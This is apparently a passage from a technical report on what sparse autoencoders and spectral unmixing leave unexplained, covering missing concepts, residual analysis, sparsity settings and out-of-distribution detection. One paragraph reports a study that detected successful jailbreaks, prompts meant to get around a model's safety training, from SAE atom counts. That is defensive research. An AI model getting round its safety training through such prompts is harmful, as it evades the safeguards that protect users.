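The reconstruction keeps 99% of the energy and has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, but it reverses the answer. The only concept in the explanation, u, counted against the original answer. The theorem still holds. L is √(3² + 0.2²), or about 3.007, and the reconstruction error is 1, so the bound allows a change of up to 3.007, and the actual change is 3. The bound guarantees the right answer here only if the reconstruction error is below about 0.33, which means keeping roughly 99.9% of the energy.

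Averages can hide this further. If v appears in only one input out of 100 and the other 99 activations are exactly 10u, the reconstruction keeps 99.99% of the total energy and gives the right answer 99% of the time, but it gets every "yes" wrong. Using a different function of the concept weights couldn't help, because the weight on u is 10 for every input.

Adding a similar word can restore the answer without fixing the explanation. Suppose the list gains a word that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with v, is perpendicular to u, and stands for something that isn't in the image. Least squares gives it a weight of 0.9, which restores 0.81 of v and raises the score to +0.43. The rebuilt activation now gives the right answer, but the explanation attributes that answer to an absent concept.

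## Measurements of what sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from a model's activations, so unlike a word list, it can include concepts that nobody has put into words. It can still miss concepts, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a complete set of concepts.

### How training chooses the atoms

In the notation used so far, an SAE computes a list of weights x from an activation y, and then a rebuilt activation ŷ:

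x = σ(Wy + b), ŷ = Dx + c

W is the encoder's matrix, the columns of D are the atoms, b and c are offsets, and σ sets most of the weights to zero. Training typically runs through hundreds of millions of activations and adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(x)

where S is a penalty that favours few active atoms. SAEs differ mainly in σ and S. The simplest kind sets negative weights to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, as the lasso does. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest weights and needs no penalty, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k, so that some inputs can use more atoms than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each atom and penalises the number of atoms that exceed it. Researchers call the average number of active atoms per input L0.

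This objective does not refer to concepts. People, or more often another language model, name the atoms afterwards based on the inputs that activate them.

D is fixed once training ends. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used SAEs to examine how language models represent unfamiliar text. Such text took more atoms to describe than text like the training data, and often had a larger reconstruction error. A fixed dictionary would produce both effects if it lacked some of the text's concepts and approximated them with several neighbouring atoms, but unfamiliar text may also involve more concepts.

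### Why a concept may get no atom

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculate how much adding an atom lowers the loss in a simple case. If a concept has strength one and occurs in a share p of inputs, giving it an atom lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). An SAE with N atoms therefore minimizes its loss by covering the N most frequent concepts. An atom that removes 0.1% of a unit of error on a tenth of all tokens reduces the reconstruction error a hundred times more than an atom for a concept that occurs in one token per million.

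Even very large dictionaries miss concepts that the model has. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name individual streets in many of them, but in an SAE with 34 million atoms, researchers found atoms for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The concepts an SAE leaves out also depend on the text it was trained on. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no atoms for a chat model's refusal to answer, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Anyone using an SAE trained on general text to explain a refusal would have got a list of other concepts.

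An SAE can also fail to find concepts that are common in its training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial activations, made by adding up random directions from a known set of 3,200. When all directions were equally frequent, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a fairly good fit. Yet the BatchTopK design closely matched (with a cosine similarity above 0.8) only three of the 3,200 directions, while the TopK design matched 99.9%. When some directions were much more frequent than others, TopK matched 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Unlike random directions, real concepts come in hierarchies and correlated groups, so these percentages can't be carried over to a language model. But they do show that the variance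 explained is a poor measure of how many of the true directions an SAE has found.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a strong concept can disappear without any reconstruction error. Three concepts share two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel. An SAE with exactly the right three atoms returns weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The rebuilt activation equals the original, but the strongest concept now looks weaker than the first, and the third is gone. Cui and colleagues prove that, in a simplified SAE without offsets, full recovery is guaranteed when concepts are so rare that hardly any two occur together, but not in general.

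### Splitting the unexplained part

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) began the systematic study of the residual, the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. They asked how much of this "dark matter" consists of concepts that a larger SAE could learn.

They used released SAEs for three open language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE they computed the residual e = y − ŷ on about 247,000 activations. They then fit a matrix B on 150,000 of these to predict the residual from the activation, and tested it on the rest. This splits the residual into a linear error, By, and a nonlinear error, e − By.

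A missing concept would tend to show up in the linear part of the residual. If the concept's direction m is perpendicular to every atom and to everything else in the activation y, the residual contains am, where a is the concept's strength, and a matrix can compute am exactly from y. No matrix can reproduce errors that depend on a threshold, such as those from an atom that activates only above a certain strength, which removes strong instances of its concept from the residual but leaves weak ones.

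B predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. The predictable share of the residual was lower in wider SAEs and in those with more active atoms.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0, so the improvement came from reducing the linear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the team fitted the unexplained fraction of variance as 0.186 + 2.708m^−0.317, where m is the number of atoms. This gives about 31% for 16,000 atoms and 22% for a million, approaching 18.6% as the dictionary grows. That limit is extrapolated from existing SAEs and would apply to this method at this sparsity. A different method might get below it.

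Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a user can't expect a bigger dictionary to fix the worst-explained inputs first.

Several further tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual differ. The team trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from one Gemma SAE. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part. Labels for the linear-part SAE's atoms were also about 5 percentage points better at predicting when the atoms were active. These differences are small and come from a single starting SAE. Both parts matter to the model's predictions, since adding either one back to the rebuilt activation reduced the loss in prediction quality roughly in proportion to the part's size.

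The team also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by replacing the encoder with a greedy search for better weights on the same atoms. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so bad encoding is not its main cause.

The linear part is still an imperfect measure of missing concepts. An SAE that returned every activation 10% too short would have a perfectly predictable residual, yet it might lack no concepts. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google released for Gemma 2, shorten activations by about 10%. But the predicted residual had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shortening explains only part of that residual.

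The opposite error is harder to check, because dark matter excludes the part of a missing concept that other atoms absorb. That part was 72% of the concept's energy in the earlier example with "wheel" and "stripes".

### Different fractions under one name

Published figures for how much SAEs leave unexplained vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, lists four of these figures.

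| Quantity | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Variance of the activations, extrapolated to an unlimited number of atoms | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
| Influence along paths from input to output | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

The third figure comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a method related to the SAE that predicts what parts of the network compute instead of rebuilding one layer's activation. Researchers at Anthropic traced paths from the input words to the output and weighted them by strength. Paths that passed through at least one residual made up 39% of the total weight, compared with 63% when each layer had a separate dictionary. Part of that improvement may come from shorter paths, since the average length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3 and a shorter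 path has fewer steps where a residual could appear. A second score, based on individual connections, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

The last row is the researchers' own judgement of their explanations, which they call difficult to quantify precisely. The table does not show that Haiku is harder to explain than Sonnet.

Shi and colleagues also correct the claim, in Engels and colleagues' summary, that a linear map can predict "about half" of the error vector. The claim is based on an average over the activation's dimensions that weights each dimension equally, regardless of its variance. Suppose an error vector has two dimensions, one with a variance of 9 that is 90% predictable and one with a variance of 1 that is 10% predictable. The average is 50%, but 82% of the total variance is predictable. The true share for these SAEs could be higher or lower than half.

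A more serious problem is that variance is a poor measure of what a model uses. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 atoms to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two.

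A component that holds little of the variance can also have a large effect on the output. In an Anthropic report by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), one component of a concept's vector held a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance. When the researchers swapped this component for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. No one has yet replicated this on an open model. If it holds more widely, an SAE could explain over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what affects the answer. Completeness would detect this because it compares outputs.

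### Training on one subject

If an SAE leaves out rare concepts because its size is limited, it should do better when it covers only one subject. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance and licensing exams. They compared these SAEs with the general Gemma Scope SAEs.

The clinical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general SAEs over the whole range of L0 values. Replacing the model's activations with the clinical SAEs' reconstructions also harmed its word predictions less. A linear map could predict less of the clinical SAEs' residual, as one would expect if they had learned concepts that the general SAEs lacked. But the nonlinear fraction was higher, so specialising did not remove the nonlinear part, which Engels and colleagues had found hard to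 remove.

The general SAEs appear to have missed specific clinical concepts. The team's examples of atoms from the clinical SAE include infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste, and fractures of the femur. Their examples from a general SAE, on the same kind of text, include the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get". The general SAE's atoms are accurate, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the patient from a list of them.

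An automated test of the labels would not reveal this difference, because it measures how well a label predicts when its atom is active. The label for "often" scored 0.98 and the one for taste sensations 0.94. The clinical SAE also learned atoms for some word fragments, such as one for "lapse" that responds to "prolapse" of a heart valve or a uterus.

Some of the clinical SAE's advantage may come from the format of the questions, which the team put into a uniform layout to avoid using atoms on the structure of the text. They trained the SAE on 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million. A doctor's hurried notes would be a harder test. The clinical SAE also covers a narrower subject, so it would presumably do worse than Gemma Scope on a legal contract.

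### When the number of active atoms is wrong

The sparsity setting can matter more than dictionary size. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that two AI models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, compute for each pixel of satellite data. With 16 atoms active per pixel, increasing the dictionary from 512 atoms to 2,048 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. Changing the number of active atoms had a much larger effect.

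Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong atoms. Most researchers have treated L0 as a matter of taste, a trade-off between short lists of active atoms and accurate reconstructions.

An invented example shows why. Suppose two perpendicular concepts, "dog" and "lead", both have strength one. Each occurs alone in 10% of inputs, and they occur together in another 10%. Suppose also that an SAE can use only one atom per input. If its atoms exactly match "dog" and "lead", it reconstructs single concepts perfectly but omits one concept from each pair, so its average squared error is 0.10. If each atom instead turns 22.5 degrees towards the other concept, the SAE reconstructs single concepts slightly less accurately but pairs much more accurately, and the average error falls to 0.059.

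The "dog" atom now contains a good deal of lead. Most of the texts that activate it are still about dogs, so its label would probably not change. Even a very small turn lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct atoms even if it starts with them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result.

Their smallest experiment used five concepts in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution, set its L0 to 1.8, and continued training. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, and its direction leaked into the atoms for all four. When they made that concept tend to occur without the others, the four atoms picked up a negative amount of its direction instead. They suggest that in a language model, an atom for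 French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

A larger test had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average.

| L0 during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every atom mixes several concepts |
| 11 | The atoms match the true concepts |
| 18 | Some atoms mix concepts, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct atoms had an error of 4.88. The usual comparison, reconstruction error at equal sparsity, would therefore have ranked the trained SAE above the correct one. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully repair an SAE that had started with L0 too low, but an SAE that had started with L0 too high did recover.

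Too tight a limit also did the most harm on DLR's field, but it distorted only the abundances, not the spectra. In an SAE, too tight a limit also changes the atoms, so even a later fit that allowed more atoms would use a damaged dictionary.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging it indirectly by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which should rise when the atoms contain pieces of the same concepts. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In the SAEs they trained with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of over 100 tasks, small groups of atoms were also best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200.

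The two measures agree on which L0 settings are too low, and many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measures are less useful for finding an exact value. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a long range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some atoms seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every atom.

An L0 of 200 is also impractical for explanations, since nobody will read 200 concepts for each word of a text. A tool can show only the ten largest, but the model's answer may depend on the other 190. The result may also affect the dark matter measurements, many of which used SAEs with an L0 of about 60. Those SAEs were trained on other layers, and often on a larger model, so the value of 200 may not apply to them. If it does, the measured residual came from SAEs whose atoms were partly mixed.

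### Concepts that form curves

So far, this report has treated each concept as a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. The days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Shi and colleagues describe work that found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Researchers call a concept of this kind a feature manifold.

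Two atoms and their negatives are enough to span the plane of a circle, but an SAE can lower its loss by using more. If each point on the circle uses only its nearest atom, four evenly spaced atoms leave 18% of the energy unexplained on average, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that each atom covered a short arc. Adding atoms kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens.

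In the team's model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n atoms falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the number of atoms. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary ten times as large multiplies the number of concepts found by only about 5.4, because most of the new atoms go to refining common curves.

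A single curved concept can take up most of an SAE's atoms. In a simulation where only the most common concept was curved and its loss fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million concepts, and almost all the remaining atoms went to that one curve.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave like this, because no one knows the true values of α and β. Their most reassuring result was that SAEs stopped gaining from extra atoms early on when the points on circles and spheres also varied in distance from the centre. If concepts in real models vary in strength in the same way, SAEs may use few atoms on curves.

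There is some evidence of tiling in real models. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), as reported by Shi and colleagues, examined several curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs. The variance explained kept rising with more atoms, well past the number needed to span each curve. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some atoms that responded to a decade and others that responded to the last digit. An explanation of "1987" might then list "the 1980s" and "years ending in 7", which are both true but leave out the model's continuous representation of time. Curves could also explain some of the tight clusters that Fel and colleagues found among the atoms for DINOv2.

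### The case for using SAEs to find unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept many of the negative results on SAEs but argue that these results come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. In those tests, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect it or strengthen it in the model's output.

SAEs do poorly at detecting concepts and at getting models to mention them. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used SAE weights did no better than those that used the original activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that several simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than SAEs did, and that a plain instruction in the prompt was better at getting a model to mention a concept. Peng and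 colleagues point out that a rebuilt activation contains less information than the original, so Kantamneni's result is not surprising.

They recommend using SAEs to find concepts that nobody has named yet. In their main example, Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on vectors for news headlines, picked the atoms that best predicted readers' engagement, and turned the atoms' labels into hypotheses. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than several others, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

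The other example comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and an atom for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this with interventions.

In both cases the SAE only supplied candidates, and researchers tested them against other evidence. If an atom labelled "protests" misses half of the headlines about protests, a researcher can relabel the headlines without the SAE and check whether protests attract readers. This works well for unreliable atoms but doesn't help with missing concepts, because a concept without an atom never becomes a candidate for testing. The argument therefore supports using SAEs to show that a concept is present. For an auditor who wants to show that a model is not using a concept, its absence from the list is weak evidence.

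### Omission is easier to measure than misnaming

Nobody knows which concepts a trained language model actually uses, so most work on real models measures omission, meaning the variance, influence or predictive quality that the atoms fail to reproduce. These studies don't measure how much of a missing concept's contribution the SAE assigns to other atoms.

Good labels can't settle whether an SAE has captured the concepts a model uses, because a label can predict when an atom is active even if the atom's direction has little to do with how the model represents anything. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's atoms at random directions and trained the rest of it on real activations. Its labels scored 0.87 on an automated test, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

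Perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which atoms an SAE learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that are all multiples of one direction, v. Two atoms that are each 80 degrees from v, on opposite sides, rebuild such an activation exactly because their components perpendicular to v cancel. The perpendicular direction is arbitrary, so another SAE can reach zero error with atoms almost perpendicular to the first pair. In this example, each atom needs a weight 2.9 times the activation's length. Removing one atom produces an error 8.3 times the energy of the whole activation, so the atom looks extremely important even though it hardly resembles v.

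Games provide a partial check, because the rules define some of the information a model needs. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained on a model of chess moves. Simple probes could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations with a score of 0.98 out of 1. When the researchers instead looked for a single atom that matched each property of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48. Much less of the information in the model was readable from the dictionary. This is another case of omission, though here the missing concepts can be named.

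The closest thing to a measurement of misnaming in a real model concerns spelling. Suppose an SAE has one atom for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But if the "short" atom also contains the direction for "starts with S", it can produce the same reconstruction alone, with a lower sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" atom then does not activate on "short", which researchers call absorption.

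Chanin and colleagues, in work that Shi and colleagues review, found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. An atom for words starting with S was fairly reliable but did not activate on "short", where an atom for that word did. Removing the "short" atom sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other atom had little effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers took out only the part of the "short" atom that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. So the model was using the first letter and the dictionary had an atom for it, but the effect was attributed to the "short" atom. In a wider set of SAEs, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases on average, and more in large and very sparse dictionaries. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and they cover only first letters, a concept so simple that people know in advance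 when it should appear.

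## Residual tests: detecting that a component is missing

Someone explaining a single pixel or activation rarely knows what the dictionary lacks, but they can examine the residual. If the dictionary is complete and the weights are about right, the residual should contain only noise. If the residual is larger than the noise, or has a pattern that noise would not produce, that is evidence that something is missing or mismatched.

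### How small a missing component can be

The simplest test adds up the squared residual over all B bands and compares the total with what noise alone would give. If the noise is independent in each band with standard deviation σ, and the fit uses k atoms, noise contributes (B − k)σ² on average. This contribution varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of σ²√(2(B − k)). A missing component of strength a, at an angle θ to the dictionary's span, adds a² sin²θ, because only its part orthogonal to the span reaches the residual.

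Suppose a camera has 200 bands with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 in each, and the missing material has a weight of 0.3 and a spectrum of length one. With only a few atoms in the fit, noise contributes about 0.020 to the squared residual, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the missing spectrum is at 60 degrees to the span of those atoms, it adds 0.0675, or about 34 standard deviations.

| Angle between the missing spectrum and the dictionary's span | Excess in one pixel | Excess averaged over 100 pixels |
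|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 34 standard deviations | 340 |
| 8 degrees | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 degrees | 0.12 | 1.2 |

At 8 degrees, a threshold that noise alone crosses in 1% of pixels would flag only about 7% of the pixels that contain the material. Averaging the squared residuals of 100 such pixels reduces the random variation tenfold, which makes the excess obvious. At 3 degrees, a common distance in mineral libraries, the excess would reach three standard deviations only after averaging about 600 pixels. Brighter materials are easier to detect. One that reflects 30% of the light in every band has a spectrum of length 4.2, which makes its excess 18 times as large.

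Averaging works only if the analyst knows the noise level. If the true noise is 0.0104 instead of the assumed 0.01, 100 pixels with nothing missing will show an excess of about eight standard deviations, nearly the same as the material at 8 degrees produces. More pixels don't help, because the error in the noise level is the same in all of them.

The residual's pattern is harder to confuse with noise than its size is. If all 100 pixels contain a similar share of the material, the analyst can average the residual spectra before squaring them. Random noise then mostly cancels, and the material at 8 degrees stands out by 87 standard deviations. The noise would have to be three times its assumed level to produce the same excess.

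However, library mismatch also leaves a consistent pattern. If a known material has a weight of 0.7 and its library spectrum is off by 5 degrees, in a direction outside the span, the excess in one pixel is 1.9 standard deviations. That is twice the excess from the missing material at 8 degrees, so a clear alarm may come from a slightly wrong library spectrum rather than a missing material.

### Missing materials in satellite images

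In *Quantitative Subpixel Spectral Detection of Targets in Multispectral Images*, Sabol, Adams and Smith (1992) calculated detection thresholds for targets that an analyst models as part of the mixture and for targets that appear only in the residuals. An analyst who doesn't know the target's spectrum has to rely on the residuals.

In *Linear Spectral Mixing Model for Identifying Potential Missing Endmembers*, Capella Zanotta, Haertel and colleagues (2014) used residuals to search whole images for missing materials. They first unmixed every pixel into vegetation, bare soil and shade or water, the usual endmembers for natural scenes. Assuming that larger residuals come from missing endmembers, they divided the image into segments by residual. They then grouped segments with similar residuals, which probably contain the same missing material, and estimated that material's spectrum.

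The grouping uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. For every value r, it takes the share of each set that lies below r, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(r) − F₂(r)|

If 80% of the residuals in one segment lie below 0.02, but only 30% of those in another do, D is at least 0.5. With 100 independent pixels in each segment, D would exceed about 0.19 by chance less than 5% of the time, so these two segments would go into different groups. But neighbouring pixels are rarely independent, so the test can separate segments that contain the same material.

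The team tested the method on images from Landsat and the China–Brazil Earth Resources Satellite. The missing endmembers were clouds and sediment-heavy water. The method detected the regions that contained them and correctly estimated their spectra.

The residual alone can't supply such a spectrum, because the fit has already attributed part of the material's spectrum to the other endmembers. An earlier version of the work, *Residual information to estimate uncertainty and improve the spectral linear mixing model* (Zanotta, Haertel and colleagues, 2012), computed the missing spectra from the residuals and the image data together. Clouds and muddy water are easier cases because they often fill whole pixels, where the measured spectrum is close to that of the pure material. A mineral that never covers more than a tenth of a pixel would be much harder to reconstruct. Landsat's Thematic Mapper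 also has only six bands in reflected light, so fitting three endmembers leaves three dimensions for a residual, or four if the shares must sum to one.

A group of similar residuals doesn't always correspond to one missing material. *Hyperspectral Reconnaissance* describes a test in the White Mountains of California, where the researchers could compare their results with a geological map. They unmixed an airborne image using endmembers chosen by hand, kept the residual spectrum of each 15 m pixel, and looked for clusters of similar residuals. The clusters accurately outlined a granite-like intrusion, a dolomite and a silty shale, which are fairly uniform and chemically distinct. But two formations with similar mixtures of carbonate and shale shared one cluster, and each of another formation's two members was split among several clusters.

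Some researchers leave components out on purpose. In a pixel of vegetation, canopy structure and the ground beneath can account for most of the variation in reflected light. Sousa, Brodrick and colleagues (2022), in *The Spectral Mixture Residual*, propose using the residual to isolate fainter signatures, such as those of leaf traits. Even a small residual can therefore contain the information an analyst most wants.

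### Choosing an atom to add

If the residual suggests that a component is missing, the analyst can search a larger library for an entry that resembles the residual. Blake, Pellegrini and Vriesenga (1996) introduced such a method in *Subpixel material identification by residual correlation*. It decomposes each pixel independently, and they tried it on data from a well-studied area. Hudgins, Hayashi and colleagues (2001), in *Hyperspectral materials detection/identification/quantification using the residual correlation method*, developed an improved version that selects endmembers one at a time from libraries with many similar spectra. They also discuss how this similarity can affect any selection method.

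Matching the residual can pick the wrong entry even without noise. In the earlier example with "wheel" and "stripes", the residual is (0, 0, 0.265). Its cosine similarity is 0.53 with the missing concept, (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and 0.60 with the absent "ladder", (0, 0.8, 0.6), so the search would add "ladder". Comparing only the parts of the two candidates outside the existing atoms' span doesn't help, because those parts point in the same direction. With more bands, their directions usually differ, but the difference may be smaller than the noise.

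Residuals can also guide the training of a dictionary. When training pixels are chosen at random, the dictionary is more likely to learn materials that are common in the scene. Chatterjee and Yuen instead use the residuals from sparse coding to select training pixels in each round. They report correlations above 0.95 for both background and trace materials. SAEs are also more likely to learn frequent concepts, so the same approach might help there, but it would also select corrupted inputs, which leave large residuals too.

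### Rare pixels and false alarms

Anomaly detection looks for pixels that don't fit the background, without identifying what they contain. *Hyperspectral Image Denoising and Anomaly Detection Based on Low-rank and Sparse Representations* (2021) explains that the dictionary for this task has to represent the background completely and exclude the anomalies. Some methods build the dictionary from a pixel's neighbours. If the unusual material covers those neighbours too, the dictionary will include it and the residual will disappear.

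Other methods estimate the background and the anomalies together. *Turbo-GoDec* (2026) splits the image into a background made from a few underlying patterns and a sparse component that is non-zero in only a few pixels. It then scores each pixel by combining the pixel's distance from the background with an estimated probability that the pixel is an anomaly. The probability estimate takes into account that anomalous pixels tend to cluster.

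Detection can be very accurate under controlled conditions. *Joint Background-Anomaly-Noise Decomposition for Robust Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.9904 on an image of Pavia, with the noise level set to 0.01. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the method flagged 31% of the anomalous pixels and 1% of the others.

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the rest. About 1,100 pixels trigger an alarm, and 91% of those alarms are false. *Robust control of varying weak hyperspectral target detection with sparse non-negative representation* (2017) therefore controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. According to the paper,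 earlier detectors based on sparse codes were mainly reconstruction methods and offered no way to calibrate false alarms.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs to AI models

In AI, similar methods belong to out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes some methods that look for unusual reconstruction errors and others that look for inputs whose codes are not sparse.

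*At the Edge of Understanding* combines these two signs in what it calls an energy score:

F = ‖y − Dx‖²/s + Σ xᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which atom i was active. The second term counts rare atoms more heavily. An atom active in 1% of training examples adds 4.6 times its weight to the score, while one active in half of them adds nothing.

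The team trained a small language model, and an SAE for it, on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They added typos to some words and flagged any text whose score was too far above the training average. This table gives the results for stories with typos in 80% of the words.

| Threshold above the training average | Ordinary stories flagged | Stories with typos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% |
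| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% |

This is an easy test, because few real texts have typos in most of their words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of ordinary stories. The team also tried to tell successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by counting extra active atoms. A classifier based on this count correctly identified about 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 68% of the unsuccessful ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

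In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compare only the codes and ignore the reconstruction error. They train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and compute the average code for each class. For a new image, they measure the cosine similarity between its code and the average code for the predicted class. They then average the similarity over the layers and flag the image as unfamiliar if the result is low.

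The next table shows how many unfamiliar images they detected with two classifiers when the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Detected with ViT | Detected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Textures | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| A deliberately hard set of objects (SSB-Hard) | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| Average over eight sets | 73.6% | 69.5% |

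With ViT, the method had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven alternatives. It still missed about five out of six images in the hard set. An unfamiliar object that resembles a known class probably activates many of the same atoms as that class does.

Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge whether the labels of the most active atoms suited the images. They used 200 familiar images, 200 with unfamiliar content and 200 with changes such as corruption or a different style. The labels matched the familiar images more often than the others, especially in later layers. This may be spurious selection, but it is also possible that the classifier itself represents an unfamiliar object as a mixture of known ones. The labels could then describe the activation correctly even when they are wrong about the image.

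### Why activations have no known noise level

An analyst can measure a camera's noise by recording the same evenly lit panel many times. A neural network computes the same activation every time it processes the same input, apart from rounding errors. Measuring an activation's noise this way would give a value near zero, so nearly every residual would be significant.

Researchers therefore compare a residual with those of ordinary inputs, as the energy score does when it divides by s. But ordinary residuals already contain missing concepts and errors in the weights. If the dictionary lacks a common concept, it raises the baseline, so inputs that contain the concept look normal.

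The spread of ordinary residuals also limits what the test can detect. Suppose a dictionary leaves 15% of the energy unexplained in ordinary activations, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A new missing concept that carries 10% of an activation's energy adds about 7.5 points (2.5 standard deviations) to the unexplained share if it lies at 60 degrees to the dictionary's span, but only 1.9 points (0.6 standard deviations) at 26 degrees. Averaging over many inputs that contain the concept would help, but a user looking for an unknown concept doesn't know which inputs those are.

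### Unfamiliar inputs and missing concepts

An unfamiliar input and a missing concept are different findings, and either can occur without the other. The SAEs described earlier would lack atoms for refusal even if the model had refused thousands of requests. Conversely, an unusual input may combine familiar concepts in a new way, and the dictionary may have an atom for each.

An SAE can use extra atoms when text contains typos, and the cause is hard to identify. *At the Edge of Understanding* interprets these atoms as spurious concepts that the language model infers from the misspelled text. This is plausible because typos also harm the model's answers. Typos in 5% of the words in exam questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. But the SAE could also use extra atoms because its dictionary lacks concepts for misspelling. Training another SAE on text that includes typos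 could help test this. If a few atoms specific to misspelling replaced the extra ones, the original dictionary probably lacked those concepts.

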